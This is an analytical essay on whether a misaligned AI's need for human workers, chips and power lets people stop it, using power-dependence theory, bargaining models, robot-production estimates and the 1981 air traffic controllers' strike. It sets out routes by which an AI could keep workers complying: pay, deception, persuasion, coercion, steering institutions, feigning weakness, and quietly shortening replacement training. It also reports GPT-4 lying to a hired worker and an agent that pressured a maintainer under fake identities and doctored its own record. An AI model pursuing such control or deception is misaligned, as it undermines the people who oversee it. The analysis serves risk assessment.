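# Whether an AI's dependence on human workers lets people stop it

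## The argument from dependence and the reply to it

AI systems run on things that people make and look after. Workers in fabrication plants ("fabs") produce the chips, builders put up the data centers that hold them, and power companies and repair crews keep everything running. These facts play a part in the debate over misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that such systems could carry out a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over what happens to humanity, whether or not they use force. Others find this hard to credit while the AI still needs human beings to keep its lights on. Their reasoning, the argument from dependence, has four steps:

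1. An AI system, misaligned or not, needs labor, chips, electricity and repairs.
2. For now, only people supply these things.
3. People can stop supplying them.
4. So people can stop the AI, or make it change course by threatening to.

Steps 1 and 2 describe dependence, meaning that the AI needs something only people supply. Step 4 describes leverage, meaning that people can change what the AI does by withholding what it needs, or by credibly threatening to. Anyone who relies on the argument assumes that dependence brings leverage.

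Many people have trusted something like this. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, collects several statements of the hope, including one by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Brynjolfsson wrote that as long as AI complements human work, people "retain bargaining power in labor markets and in political decision-making". He was writing about ordinary economic life, not a hostile machine, but the idea extends easily to that case.

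One reply to the argument is to deny step 2 and predict that robots will take over the work. That would take an enormous amount of machinery, and the prediction could be wrong by decades. The reply that matters more in the meantime is to grant step 2 and argue that a misaligned AI need not replace the workers if it can keep them working.

The crew that cools a data center could shut off the cooling by closing a valve, but the reply gives three reasons they might not. The first is incentives. The AI, or a company it runs, might pay the crew so well that they and their town would lose a great deal if the site closed. The second is deception. The crew might believe that the site serves ordinary customers, or that the AI inside it does what its developers want. The third is institutions. The crew might take orders from a manager who answers to a board or a ministry, while the AI steers whoever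 is at the top. Real cases would probably combine these, since a well-paid crew has less reason to ask who the customer is.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, worked out the link between needing someone and obeying them. Emerson objected to sentences like "X has power", because the same person can dominate one neighbor and defer to another. Power belongs to a relation between two parties, and he located it in the other side's need:

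$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$

The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and falls with how easily B can reach those goals without A. Emerson gives only the direction of these effects and leaves the question of how they combine to experiments.

Emerson's running example is two children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighborhood and befriends one of them. Neither of the first two children has changed, but the one with a new friend now needs the other less, and Emerson expects that child to gradually start dominating their games.

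Now let A be the people who run the power plants and B the AI. Almost any goal an AI might pursue requires it to keep running, so it has a great deal at stake, and while nobody else can run the plants it has no alternative. By Emerson's equation the people have a lot of power over it. (Emerson's "actors" are persons and groups. Stretching the theory to an AI takes only the assumption that the system behaves as if it had goals, and Mohseni makes the same assumption without any claim about what goes on inside.)

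People who make the argument from dependence tend to leave out that the equation also runs the other way. Since $P_{ba} = D_{ab}$, whatever people come to need from the AI gives it power over them, and the net advantage is the difference between the two powers. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson in this direction. A person who lets an AI keep track of commitments and preferences gradually loses the ability to manage without it, while the AI does not need the person's memory. If a hospital system or a tax office came to depend on an AI in this way, shutting it down would hurt the people who did so.

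Emerson also defined power as potential, the amount of resistance from B that A *could* overcome. It becomes visible only when A makes a demand that B would rather not meet. By this definition, the crew by the valve has power over the AI even if it never touches the valve. But the argument from dependence needs leverage, which requires that somebody be in a position to use that power. Emerson left it to later research to determine the conditions under which potential power turns into action. The reply to the argument concerns this difference between having power and being able to use it.

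### How a dependent party evens things up

Emerson thought that unbalanced relations tend to change, and his equation leaves the weaker party exactly four ways to restore balance. It can want less of what the stronger party supplies, which he calls withdrawal. It can extend its network by finding other sources, as a lonely child does by making new friends. It can make the stronger party want more of what the weaker one offers, typically by conferring status. Or it can form a coalition, such as organized labor, so that the stronger party can't get what it wants elsewhere. In the argument from dependence, the AI is the weaker party, so these are its options.

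| Balancing operation | What it would mean for a dependent AI | Does the reply rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Getting by on fewer chips or less power | Hardly |
| Extending the network | Buying from rival suppliers; in the long run, building robots | Rival suppliers, yes; robots belong to the forecast that AI will replace workers |
| Giving status | Pay, profit, useful services, prestige for those who cooperate | Yes, this is the incentives form |
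| Coalition | Acting as one with other AI systems, or with some people against the rest | Yes, in the form that turns on institutions |

Emerson notes that prestige is easy to give and that many recipients value it highly. The same would hold for an AI that can provide expert advice or flattering attention with almost no effort.

The institutional form also draws on Emerson's account of authority as power that a whole group backs. In his example, a university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. An AI that steers an institution therefore inherits real authority, but only to give the kinds of orders people already accept from that institution. An energy ministry can order a utility to keep a site connected without surprising anyone,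 but much stranger orders would weaken the authority they rely on.

Persuasion fits a process that Emerson calls cost reduction and treats separately from the four operations. In cost reduction, the weaker party in a relation changes its values until meeting the other's demands is no longer painful. Workers who come to believe that the AI ought to be in charge no longer mind yielding to whatever power it has over them, but the AI still needs them as much as before.

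The table has no row for deception because deception doesn't change the equation. The AI still needs the crew as much as before, and the crew has the same power as Emerson defines it, but a deceived crew never makes a demand. Exposing the deception could therefore restore the crew's leverage very quickly, whereas a crew that depends on the AI for its living will still depend on it after learning the truth.

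Mohseni models how much an AI would have to give people to keep them working. In this model, an AI and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources, and a number $\theta$ measures the AI's independence, which is the fraction of its output it would keep if people got too little to go on working. An AI that places no value on human welfare will give people at most the fraction $1-\theta$ of the resources, because their cooperation is worth no more than that to it. Suppose AI has doubled what people can do with a given amount of resources. They then need half the total to be as well off as they were before AI, so a bargain that gives them this much is possible only if the AI would lose more than half its output without them.

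Even when a bargain that benefits people is possible, they may not get it. An AI with enough bargaining power gives people only the resources needed to keep human labor and institutions functioning. If a fifth of the resources is enough, people in the same example end up with a payoff of about 0.33 on Mohseni's scale, against 0.63 before AI, even though the AI depends on them completely. They accept because a breakdown would leave them even worse off. The condition for a good bargain depends on how replaceable people are, not on the AI's capability. Mohseni also proves that if the AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had with no deal. An AI's dependence on people in general therefore does little for any particular supplier, and leverage requires someone to control a chokepoint.

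The model treats humanity as one bargainer for most of its results and assumes that AI grows more independent as it grows more capable, so it cannot determine when people lose their leverage. It is useful here for the stage before that, where it shows workers staying in their jobs on poor terms without being tricked. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a compatible result about evolving AI populations. AI's dependence on people can favor behavior that benefits them, "but not automatically". It does so through the advantage that people give well-behaved systems in return.

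### Control without self-sufficiency

The reply appears in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the standard statements of the case for worrying about misaligned AI. Carlsmith lists ways a misaligned system might gain power. Under human labor he names payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. Under social influence he includes swaying political debate, lobbying and other interference with legal processes, weakening institutions, and backing particular politicians or companies. Most of these fall under the forms described above. Coercion fits most naturally with incentives, since threats, like payments, change what a worker stands to gain or lose by cooperating.

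Carlsmith presents the list as possibilities and gives no evidence that any of them would work. Some of his qualifications also support the argument from dependence. He writes that getting from seeking power to having it is "non-trivial", that an AI could control automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure that requires human workers, and that large industrial projects are hard to hide. But he also thinks an AI's main route to power could be largely peaceful, through goods and services that people want, which would require much less hiding.

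Ajeya Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, has described what it would take for AI to stop depending on people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Using robots, the systems would have to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centers. Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still run the power plants because nobody has handed the job over, the AI population is not self-sufficient, however capable it is. Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten.

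Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also be destroying themselves. The argument from dependence is strongest here, since an AI that needs people has a strong reason not to exterminate them. But Cotra immediately grants that AI systems might effectively take over the world and keep robust control "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks". She gives this point one sentence and doesn't argue for it. Still, it separates two dangers that the argument from dependence treats as one, extermination and takeover, because an AI could need people alive and working and still rule them.

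Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still do odd jobs along the supply chain, and nobody can tell how hard those people would be to replace. If she is right, no one will be able to predict when AI's dependence on human workers will end.

### How much time logistics buys

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once argued at length online with a commenter who held that much of the probability people assign to AI catastrophe depends on an unstated assumption that a superintelligence could make logistics trivial. Without that assumption, the commenter argued, an AI could not strike at once. It would first have to acquire chips and robots, which is slow and carries real consequences if the AI is caught, so measures for monitoring and restraining untrustworthy AI would have a much better chance of working.

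Even setting aside futuristic manufacturing, Byrnes thought an AI could earn or steal a fortune in days or weeks, break into most of the world's computers, and then get people everywhere to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. The commenter accepted that hijacking human industry was a real danger, but pointed out that making chips and robots requires a working civilization, so an AI that wrecked the economy on its way to power would cut off its own supply of them.

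Byrnes proposed a thought experiment to find out where the two disagreed. All humans are gone, and one very capable AI remains, running on a chip wired to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots to scavenge for parts. Once the commenter understood that this AI did not rely on the power grid, they conceded that it could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. The two still disagreed about how an AI would get to that point.

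In the same comment as the thought experiment, Byrnes had also written that Stalin came to rule the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence and charisma. People say they will shut down an AI if they catch it grabbing power, but somebody could have said the same about jailing Stalin. The commenter answered that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, that he already held the post of General Secretary, and that he rose by collecting loyalists and breaking alliances at well-chosen moments. He did not need to build a civilization, and others handled the logistics. The commenter added that they expected a successful AI takeover, if one happened, to go the same way. An AI's dependence on people for logistics gives them time to act, and it matters a great deal whether they have weeks or years.

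I think the commenter has the better case on speed, at least for an AI that runs in large data centers. But the Stalin example does little to support the commenter on direction, because it shows that a patient ruler can leave the supply lines to the people who already run them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has made a related point using the conquistadors. Time helps only if somebody notices what is happening and acts, and in Stalin's case years passed without anyone stopping him. Neither side had evidence of how quickly an AI could recruit people or how reliably they would keep working for it.

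### People who could refuse and never do

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) draws the distinctions needed to answer whether people lose any power if they keep the physical ability to stop an AI but never use it. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to do things, above all to build a decent life. He also separates three kinds of disempowerment. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power-over, incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization.

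The well-paid crew at the data center has not been incapacitated. Bales observes that working for an AI could even increase people's power to live as they like. Whether the AI dominates the crew depends on what makes power over a person legitimate, which is disputed. On one view, such power is legitimate only if its holder uses it for that person's benefit. A misaligned AI uses it for its own ends, so it would dominate the crew. On a looser view, it is enough that the person benefits, so good wages might mean that the AI does not dominate them.

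Disenfranchisement is the hard case. Bales follows the philosophers who hold that domination requires only the ability to control, whether or not it is used. By the same standard, people who could shut the AI down hold power over it even if they never do. They can still be disenfranchised, because his definition of disenfranchisement depends on influence over civilization, and people who never refuse anything have no influence while the AI decides civilization's direction.

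Saying that workers "could" stop an AI by refusing to work hides the differences that matter most for judging their leverage. A crew that knows it works for an AI and prefers to keep its wages could stop work tomorrow if it changed its mind. A deceived crew is physically able to close the valve but lacks the knowledge that would lead it to do so, much as a stranger could open a safe but doesn't know the combination. If stopping the AI would take ten thousand people, only a group that may never form could do it.

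Bales is skeptical of the more extreme takeover claims, and one of his doubts applies to the reply. An AI will want control over human labor only while it is in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, capable enough to get that control but not so capable that human work is useless to it, and such a zone may not exist. He also thinks trade may serve an AI better than force, since people could retaliate against force with whatever AI systems they still control. In his view, this weakens the case for radical disempowerment, and that seems right as far as violence goes. It is less reassuring about people's leverage over an AI, because the incentives version of the reply also relies on trade. Bales allows that an AI could gain power without force, through economic pressure and manipulation, but says the argument then needs more steps.

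### The five questions

Those further steps can be put as questions about a particular situation. Together they test whether dependence still gives people leverage.

1. Need: how many people does the AI depend on, and for how long? Cotra and a colleague, Lee, have tried to estimate the number. It also matters whether the AI could swap these people for others, since by Mohseni's result a supplier with identical rivals has little to bargain with.
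2. Knowledge: do those people know that there is anything to stop? Outright lies are one obstacle. Another is compartmentalization, the practice of dividing a project so that each worker knows only what their own task requires.
3. Motive: do they want to stop it, given what they earn from it and what they and others would lose?
4. Authority: who commands them, and does the AI steer that person or body?
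5. Coordination: can enough of them refuse together? This is a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all acted, but each does better by not acting.

Only the question of whether the AI needs human workers can settle the matter alone, because if it needs none, the other questions are irrelevant. Among those others, a good answer to one can sometimes make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a grid operator who gets a lawful order to disconnect a site doesn't have to know why, want to do it, or organize colleagues, as long as the person giving the order knows why and is free to give it. But if the wrong people control the same chain of command, the site stays connected against the wishes of most people who work there.

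Mohseni points out that a party whose position is weakening may do better to act while it still can, because a partner that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. An AI that expects people to act on that reasoning has a motive to look weaker than it is, so Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt AI on capability alone. Mohseni also recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power behind AI systems still requires human beings, because in the model that dependence, not capability, determines whether people can get a good bargain through exchange.

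## Counting the people an AI needs, and for how long

The answer to the first of the five questions, need, depends on more than a headcount. To tell whether a refusal would work, a judge has to find out whose work the AI can't go without, how many of those people would have to refuse, and whether the damage would come before others could learn the job.

### Tens of millions, for now

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate that the magazine Asterisk published in 2026, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, agreed. Cotra wanted someone to map the whole production stack, from mines through chip fabs to power plants, and record how many people each stage needs. She would ask how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that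 number over time.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how few people an AI could need. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people doing unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them and supply the expertise. Lee thought an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but that it would take tens of millions of people. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra clarified that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, and Lee still thought that wouldn't be enough.

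Lee's reason was mostly geography. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole to replace a cable, and somebody has to be at the mine in Chile that supplies a resource. A robot might do 99% of the work at each place and still need a person for the last 1%, and the person in Chile can't cover for one in Taiwan. Lee added that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use bad robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. If that is right, an AI that needs only a thousand people won't need them for long.

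The number of people an AI needs changes what it would have to do to keep them working. Cotra said that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious concern. Suppose an AI offered each worker an extra \$100,000 a year (an invented figure). Five thousand workers would cost it \$500 million a year, which one rich company could pay. Twenty million would cost \$2 trillion. Force would also be harder to use on the larger group. Guards could watch five thousand people in a few compounds, but keeping twenty million at work across the world's mines and power lines would take police, courts and an economy that feeds everyone. The AI would have to govern them, or control whoever does.

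The need for tens of millions of workers is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because most of them already work for ordinary wages. An AI doesn't have to bribe or threaten them as long as the economy that pays them keeps running.

The total is also a poor guide to how many people would have to refuse. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs. His reason was that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. If he is right, a few thousand people could cut off the supply of new chips. Their refusal would take effect slowly, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. A crew that shut off a site's power would have an effect much sooner, but it may be much easier to replace.

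### How long people stay necessary

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within 10 years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism about robots comes from watching them. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but that hasn't happened. He thinks today's humanoid robots have much cruder hands than people do and wear out, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Once someone builds a prototype with all of a person's abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable copies.

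Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better software would make existing designs useful, and the remaining question would be how many to build. She replied to the point about Taiwan that automating a fab worker's job would be profitable, so companies will train AI systems on it, and that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. In the Planned Obsolescence post where she defined self-sufficiency, she also doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with an interview podcast, that AI systems better than the best human experts at computer work could use human labor to build robots, and might then take over their whole supply chain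 within a year or two.

That looks fast compared with the best estimates of robot production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest limit on production is the supply of reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid in their analysis needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 3 million a year, replacing even 10 million workers one for one would take more than three years.

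Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots, so their figures don't refute Cotra. The figures do show that the expansion itself needs people. Factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. To end its dependence, an AI would first have to keep that fairly small group at work.

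Lee would watch humanoids in particular. If companies mostly build specialized machines and pair each with a person who carries parts and makes repairs, people will stay necessary even when machines do 95 to 99% of the job. Each remaining worker would have more leverage, because one person could idle a lot of expensive machinery. But with fewer workers, buying them all off would be cheaper.

In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defined a milestone for the period in between, called adequacy. A sector reaches it when removing every human from the sector would cut output by less than 100%. Farming hasn't reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields so much that giving them up would probably cut output by well over 90%, but if no human could do farm work, the machines would sit idle and output would fall by 100%. The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and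 machines each make the other more productive.

Before adequacy, a total refusal to work would cut output to zero once reserves ran out. After it, the AIs could sustain some output without people, though people may still have leverage. Cotra's next milestone, parity, arrives when removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the humans, but a sector could pass that point and still lose most of its output in a walkout. People lose this leverage entirely only at supremacy, when output would rise if they left.

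Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, power plants and the rest of the supply chain. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and production is further off. Only production matters for a power plant crew. Adequacy will be hard to notice when it arrives, because people don't hand over a job to machines that can barely do it. Workers could therefore threaten a total shutdown after the point when refusing to work would only slow things down.

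### Work that stops nothing

People could also stay employed but lose their leverage. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay on AI and political power, starts from the prediction that automation will push people into work where the human touch is part of the product, such as fitness instruction, craft brewing and live performance. These jobs may be pleasant and well paid, but a strike by every podcaster in the world would not halt an economy, as a truck drivers' strike can.

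The essayist raises the objection that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming less democratic, and replies that material work stays vital even when few people do it. About 80% of the French economy is services, but strikes in the other 20% can still paralyze the country, so office workers benefit from the power of dock workers and truck drivers. The essayist admits to disliking this reply because it is hard to falsify. If it were true, everything would look fine until machines took over the last of the material work.

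The argument is about people's power over a state, but it also applies to an AI if we consider whether the AI, rather than society, needs the work. A nurses' strike could be a disaster for a city while its data centers kept running normally. Employment figures and a job's importance to other people are therefore poor guides to workers' leverage over an AI.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

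American air traffic controllers had good reason to think their work was critical. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted a 32-hour week and better pay, and its president, Robert Poli, warned that without a deal "the skies will be silent". According to a history of the strike by their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), nearly 12,300 controllers walked out on August 3, 1981, grounding about 35% of the country's daily commercial flights. The strike was illegal, and President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 875 eventually did, and the government dismissed about 11,400. Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower*, published in Time, reported that the strikers still expected to win because they thought the system couldn't survive long without them and the government would then lift the firings.

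The striking controllers were right that they were hard to replace. According to *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400. Qualifying had taken four to five years on average. The government waived some rules and halved that time, but about half of the recruits failed the training. Four years after the strike there were 8,300 qualified controllers, and the GAO's *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan* found the number still about 2,400 short in September 1990.

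Most airline flights still operated when air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981. According to Magnuson, 65% of flights operated as scheduled on the Monday the strike began, 67% on Tuesday, 72% on Wednesday and 83% on Thursday. *Air Traffic Control System*, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation that August and September, put capacity at 75 to 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedule. The FAA lifted its last special traffic restrictions in December 1983. The 74 busiest facilities handled 7% more traffic in the first half of 1985 than in the first half of 1981, although in September 1985 they had about two-fifths fewer qualified controllers than before the strike.

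The FAA had found people who already knew the work. About 3,000 supervisors took over radar screens, beside some 2,000 controllers who hadn't joined the strike, and the military eventually lent about 800 of its own. The FAA also announced that it would hire about 1,500 temporary workers, including furloughed pilots, to distribute the slips that track each flight and do other support work, which freed the scarce experts to direct planes. It reduced the work too, by telling the 22 largest airports to cut scheduled flights by half for at least a month and by keeping planes approaching Chicago's O'Hare 20 miles apart instead of the usual five. The FAA also had some slack, since it believed before the strike that it had more controllers than it needed. FAA Intercom, the agency's staff newsletter, reported that investigators gave much of the credit to planning done before the walkout.

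Airlines reported losing nearly \$30 million a day, according to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*. Controllers' yearly overtime rose from 377,000 hours before the strike to 908,000 in 1985, and the Flight Safety Foundation, which advised GAO, concluded that the system was less safe than it had been. Recovery was very uneven. McLure (1986) told Congress in *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* that the center handling long-distance traffic around New York had replaced only 57 of the 243 qualified controllers it had lost, even though its traffic had grown by 14%.

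Because air traffic controllers took years to train, the strikers wrongly concluded that the government would have to give in. The government needed only enough controllers to keep traffic at a level it could tolerate, which turned out to be about three-quarters of normal. According to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*, the union thought the strike could work if every member joined, which left no margin for members who stayed at work.

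An AI facing a refusal might have similar options. It could shut down its less important computing, as the FAA cut flights. It could also use Cotra's earpieces to separate expertise from manual work much more thoroughly than the FAA did. But it might lack the FAA's reserve of supervisors and soldiers unless it controlled an institution that had one. Cutting back would also do little against some refusals. If a crew closes the valve on a data center's cooling, the site can't keep running at three-quarters capacity.

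### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A group of data centers employs 10,000 people to maintain its power and cooling. The AI that runs there needs only 6,000 to maintain the lowest output it would accept. It can call on 1,000 stand-ins immediately. Spare parts and fuel would last 8 weeks, and training a replacement takes 30 weeks.

The AI needs 6,000 workers and has 1,000 stand-ins, so it must keep 5,000 of its regular staff. A refusal therefore works only if more than 5,000 people join, which is just over half. In symbols, with $W$ people employed, $M$ the minimum needed and $S$ stand-ins, the number refusing must exceed

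$W - M + S$

The damage begins when the reserves run out in week 8 and ends when the replacements arrive in week 30, so the stoppage lasts 22 weeks. With $T$ weeks of training and $R$ weeks of reserves, the stoppage lasts $T - R$ weeks, and there is none if $T \le R$. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Number who must refuse | Length of stoppage |
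|---|---|---|
| None | More than 5,000 | 22 weeks |
| Reserves last 26 weeks | More than 5,000 | 4 weeks |
| 4,000 stand-ins | More than 8,000 | 22 weeks |
| The AI accepts less output and needs 4,000 workers | More than 7,000 | 22 weeks |
| Training takes 6 weeks | No number is enough | None |

Shorter training is enough by itself to make a refusal fail, because replacements are ready before anything breaks. Reserves of 30 weeks would do the same. More stand-ins, or an AI that accepts having less work done, would make a refusal harder to organize, but it could still work as long as the stand-ins can't do the whole job alone.

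Refusers are also in a stronger position when far more people stop work than the minimum needed. If 6,000 people stop, the AI is only 1,000 workers short, and if half of all recruits fail, as they did at the FAA, it has to recruit 2,000. If all 10,000 stop, it is 5,000 short and has to recruit 10,000. Finding that many people could take much longer than training them, and the arithmetic above doesn't include that time.

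Training time and reserves are also the inputs an AI could most easily change without anyone noticing a shift in power. Ordering extra spare parts looks like good management, and so does giving each technician an assistant in an earpiece. Neither changes the headcount, and the technicians might welcome the help, but with the assistant a newcomer could do their job within weeks. So anyone who has established that an AI needs 10,000 people should compare how long its reserves last with how long a replacement takes to train, and repeat the comparison whenever the tools change. For Lee's chip specialists in Taiwan, training might take decades, and even several years' worth of stored chips would run out first. If Cotra is right that an AI could learn to use their machines by trial and error, the gap could be much smaller.

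## Finding out whether people know there is anything to resist

A crew that would take 30 weeks to replace still won't close the valve if it sees no reason to. The second of the five questions, knowledge, asks whether the people an AI depends on can see one. They may not know that the AI is misaligned, or may not know that an AI is the client or employer behind their work. Or they may know whom they work for and what it wants, and believe its aims are good because it persuaded them. (Compartmentalization can also keep workers in the dark.)

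What would change people's minds varies by case. A damning test result could alarm workers who think the system is loyal, and proof that their client is an AI could alarm workers who think it is human. Workers who share the AI's aims already have the facts, so more facts may not change their minds.

### Good service as a reason not to refuse

Suppose that for five years the AI in the data center has kept the site profitable, paid everyone on time and done what its developers asked. A loyal AI would behave this way, but so would a misaligned AI that still needed the crew. The misaligned AI would behave well for the same reason it might hide its strength, to avoid prompting people to shut it off while they still could.

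A little probability shows how little the five years reveal. Evidence should change a belief only as far as it is more likely under one explanation than under the other:

$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \dfrac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{misaligned})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{loyal})}$

If both kinds of AI would serve equally well, the fraction is 1, and a technician who was 10% suspicious at the start should be just as suspicious after five good years. In practice the suspicion would probably fade, since people come to trust colleagues who treat them well. Over those years the crew would also have gained reasons to want the site to stay open.

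Suppose something odd happens that is twice as likely if the AI is misaligned as if it isn't. The technician's suspicion goes from 10% to 18%, and that of a colleague who started at 40% goes to 57%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, but only the colleague now thinks the AI is probably misaligned. In the earlier worked example, a refusal needed more than 5,000 of the 10,000 workers, so an incident that convinced only 4,000 would not stop the site.

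### A hired worker in 2023

The best-known case of a person unknowingly working for an AI comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. According to the center's log, *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers also gave it a fake name, a debit card with \$250 on it, and a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher did the clicking and typing it asked for and sent back the text of each page. The researcher overlooked unclear commands.

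GPT-4 offered \$20 and picked a worker, who opened the account. Logging in then required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed passing the puzzle to a copy of itself, so the researcher removed that step and wrote a hint in its place that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one from a screenshot, and when a second appeared, asked half-jokingly whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but it had expired by then, and the researcher ended the run to avoid bothering the worker further.

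So people supplied the plan, the money, the false name and the step that sent GPT-4 back to the worker. GPT-4 came up with the excuse itself, though the prompt included a fake name, which already suggested pretending to be human, and the Center did not publish the prompt's exact wording. Most retellings leave all this out. Joseph Cox, in Vice, quoted OpenAI's summary, which ends with the worker providing the results and omits that the login failed. An essay called *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* complains that very few readers saw the six-page log.

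The complaint is fair as far as GPT-4's initiative goes, but the worker's side of the exchange was less staged. A real person became suspicious, asked whether the client was a robot, and accepted a one-line answer that would have been hard to check. This was one person on a small, low-stakes job, so the case doesn't show how often such an answer would work. It also doesn't show whether the worker would have refused if told the truth. Someone willing to solve puzzles for a stranger might also solve them for an AI, particularly on a marketplace where AI agents hire people openly. Learning that the client is an AI gives a worker a reason to refuse only if they also think something is wrong with it.

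### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made public a case in which nobody supplied a hint. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

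The refusal is encouraging, but it depended on the maintainer being able to inspect the code, which was bad no matter who had sent it. The cooling crew could not tell from its instructions that anything was wrong, because a harmless client would also ask it to keep the pumps running. The worker in 2023 also became suspicious because the request was strange, and an AI that needs only routine labor would have much less to explain. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

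The report is also an example of evidence that could divide a workforce. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise legitimately, but in others it misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not be certain when the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the situation was fictional. One reader could cite the report as evidence that these systems will deceive people when deception serves the task, and another as evidence that a badly configured test produced strange behavior.

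### How well AI persuades, and for how long

An AI that could win people over would not have to hide from them. The strongest evidence that an AI might win people over is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with that group.

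| Persuader | Shift toward the position, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

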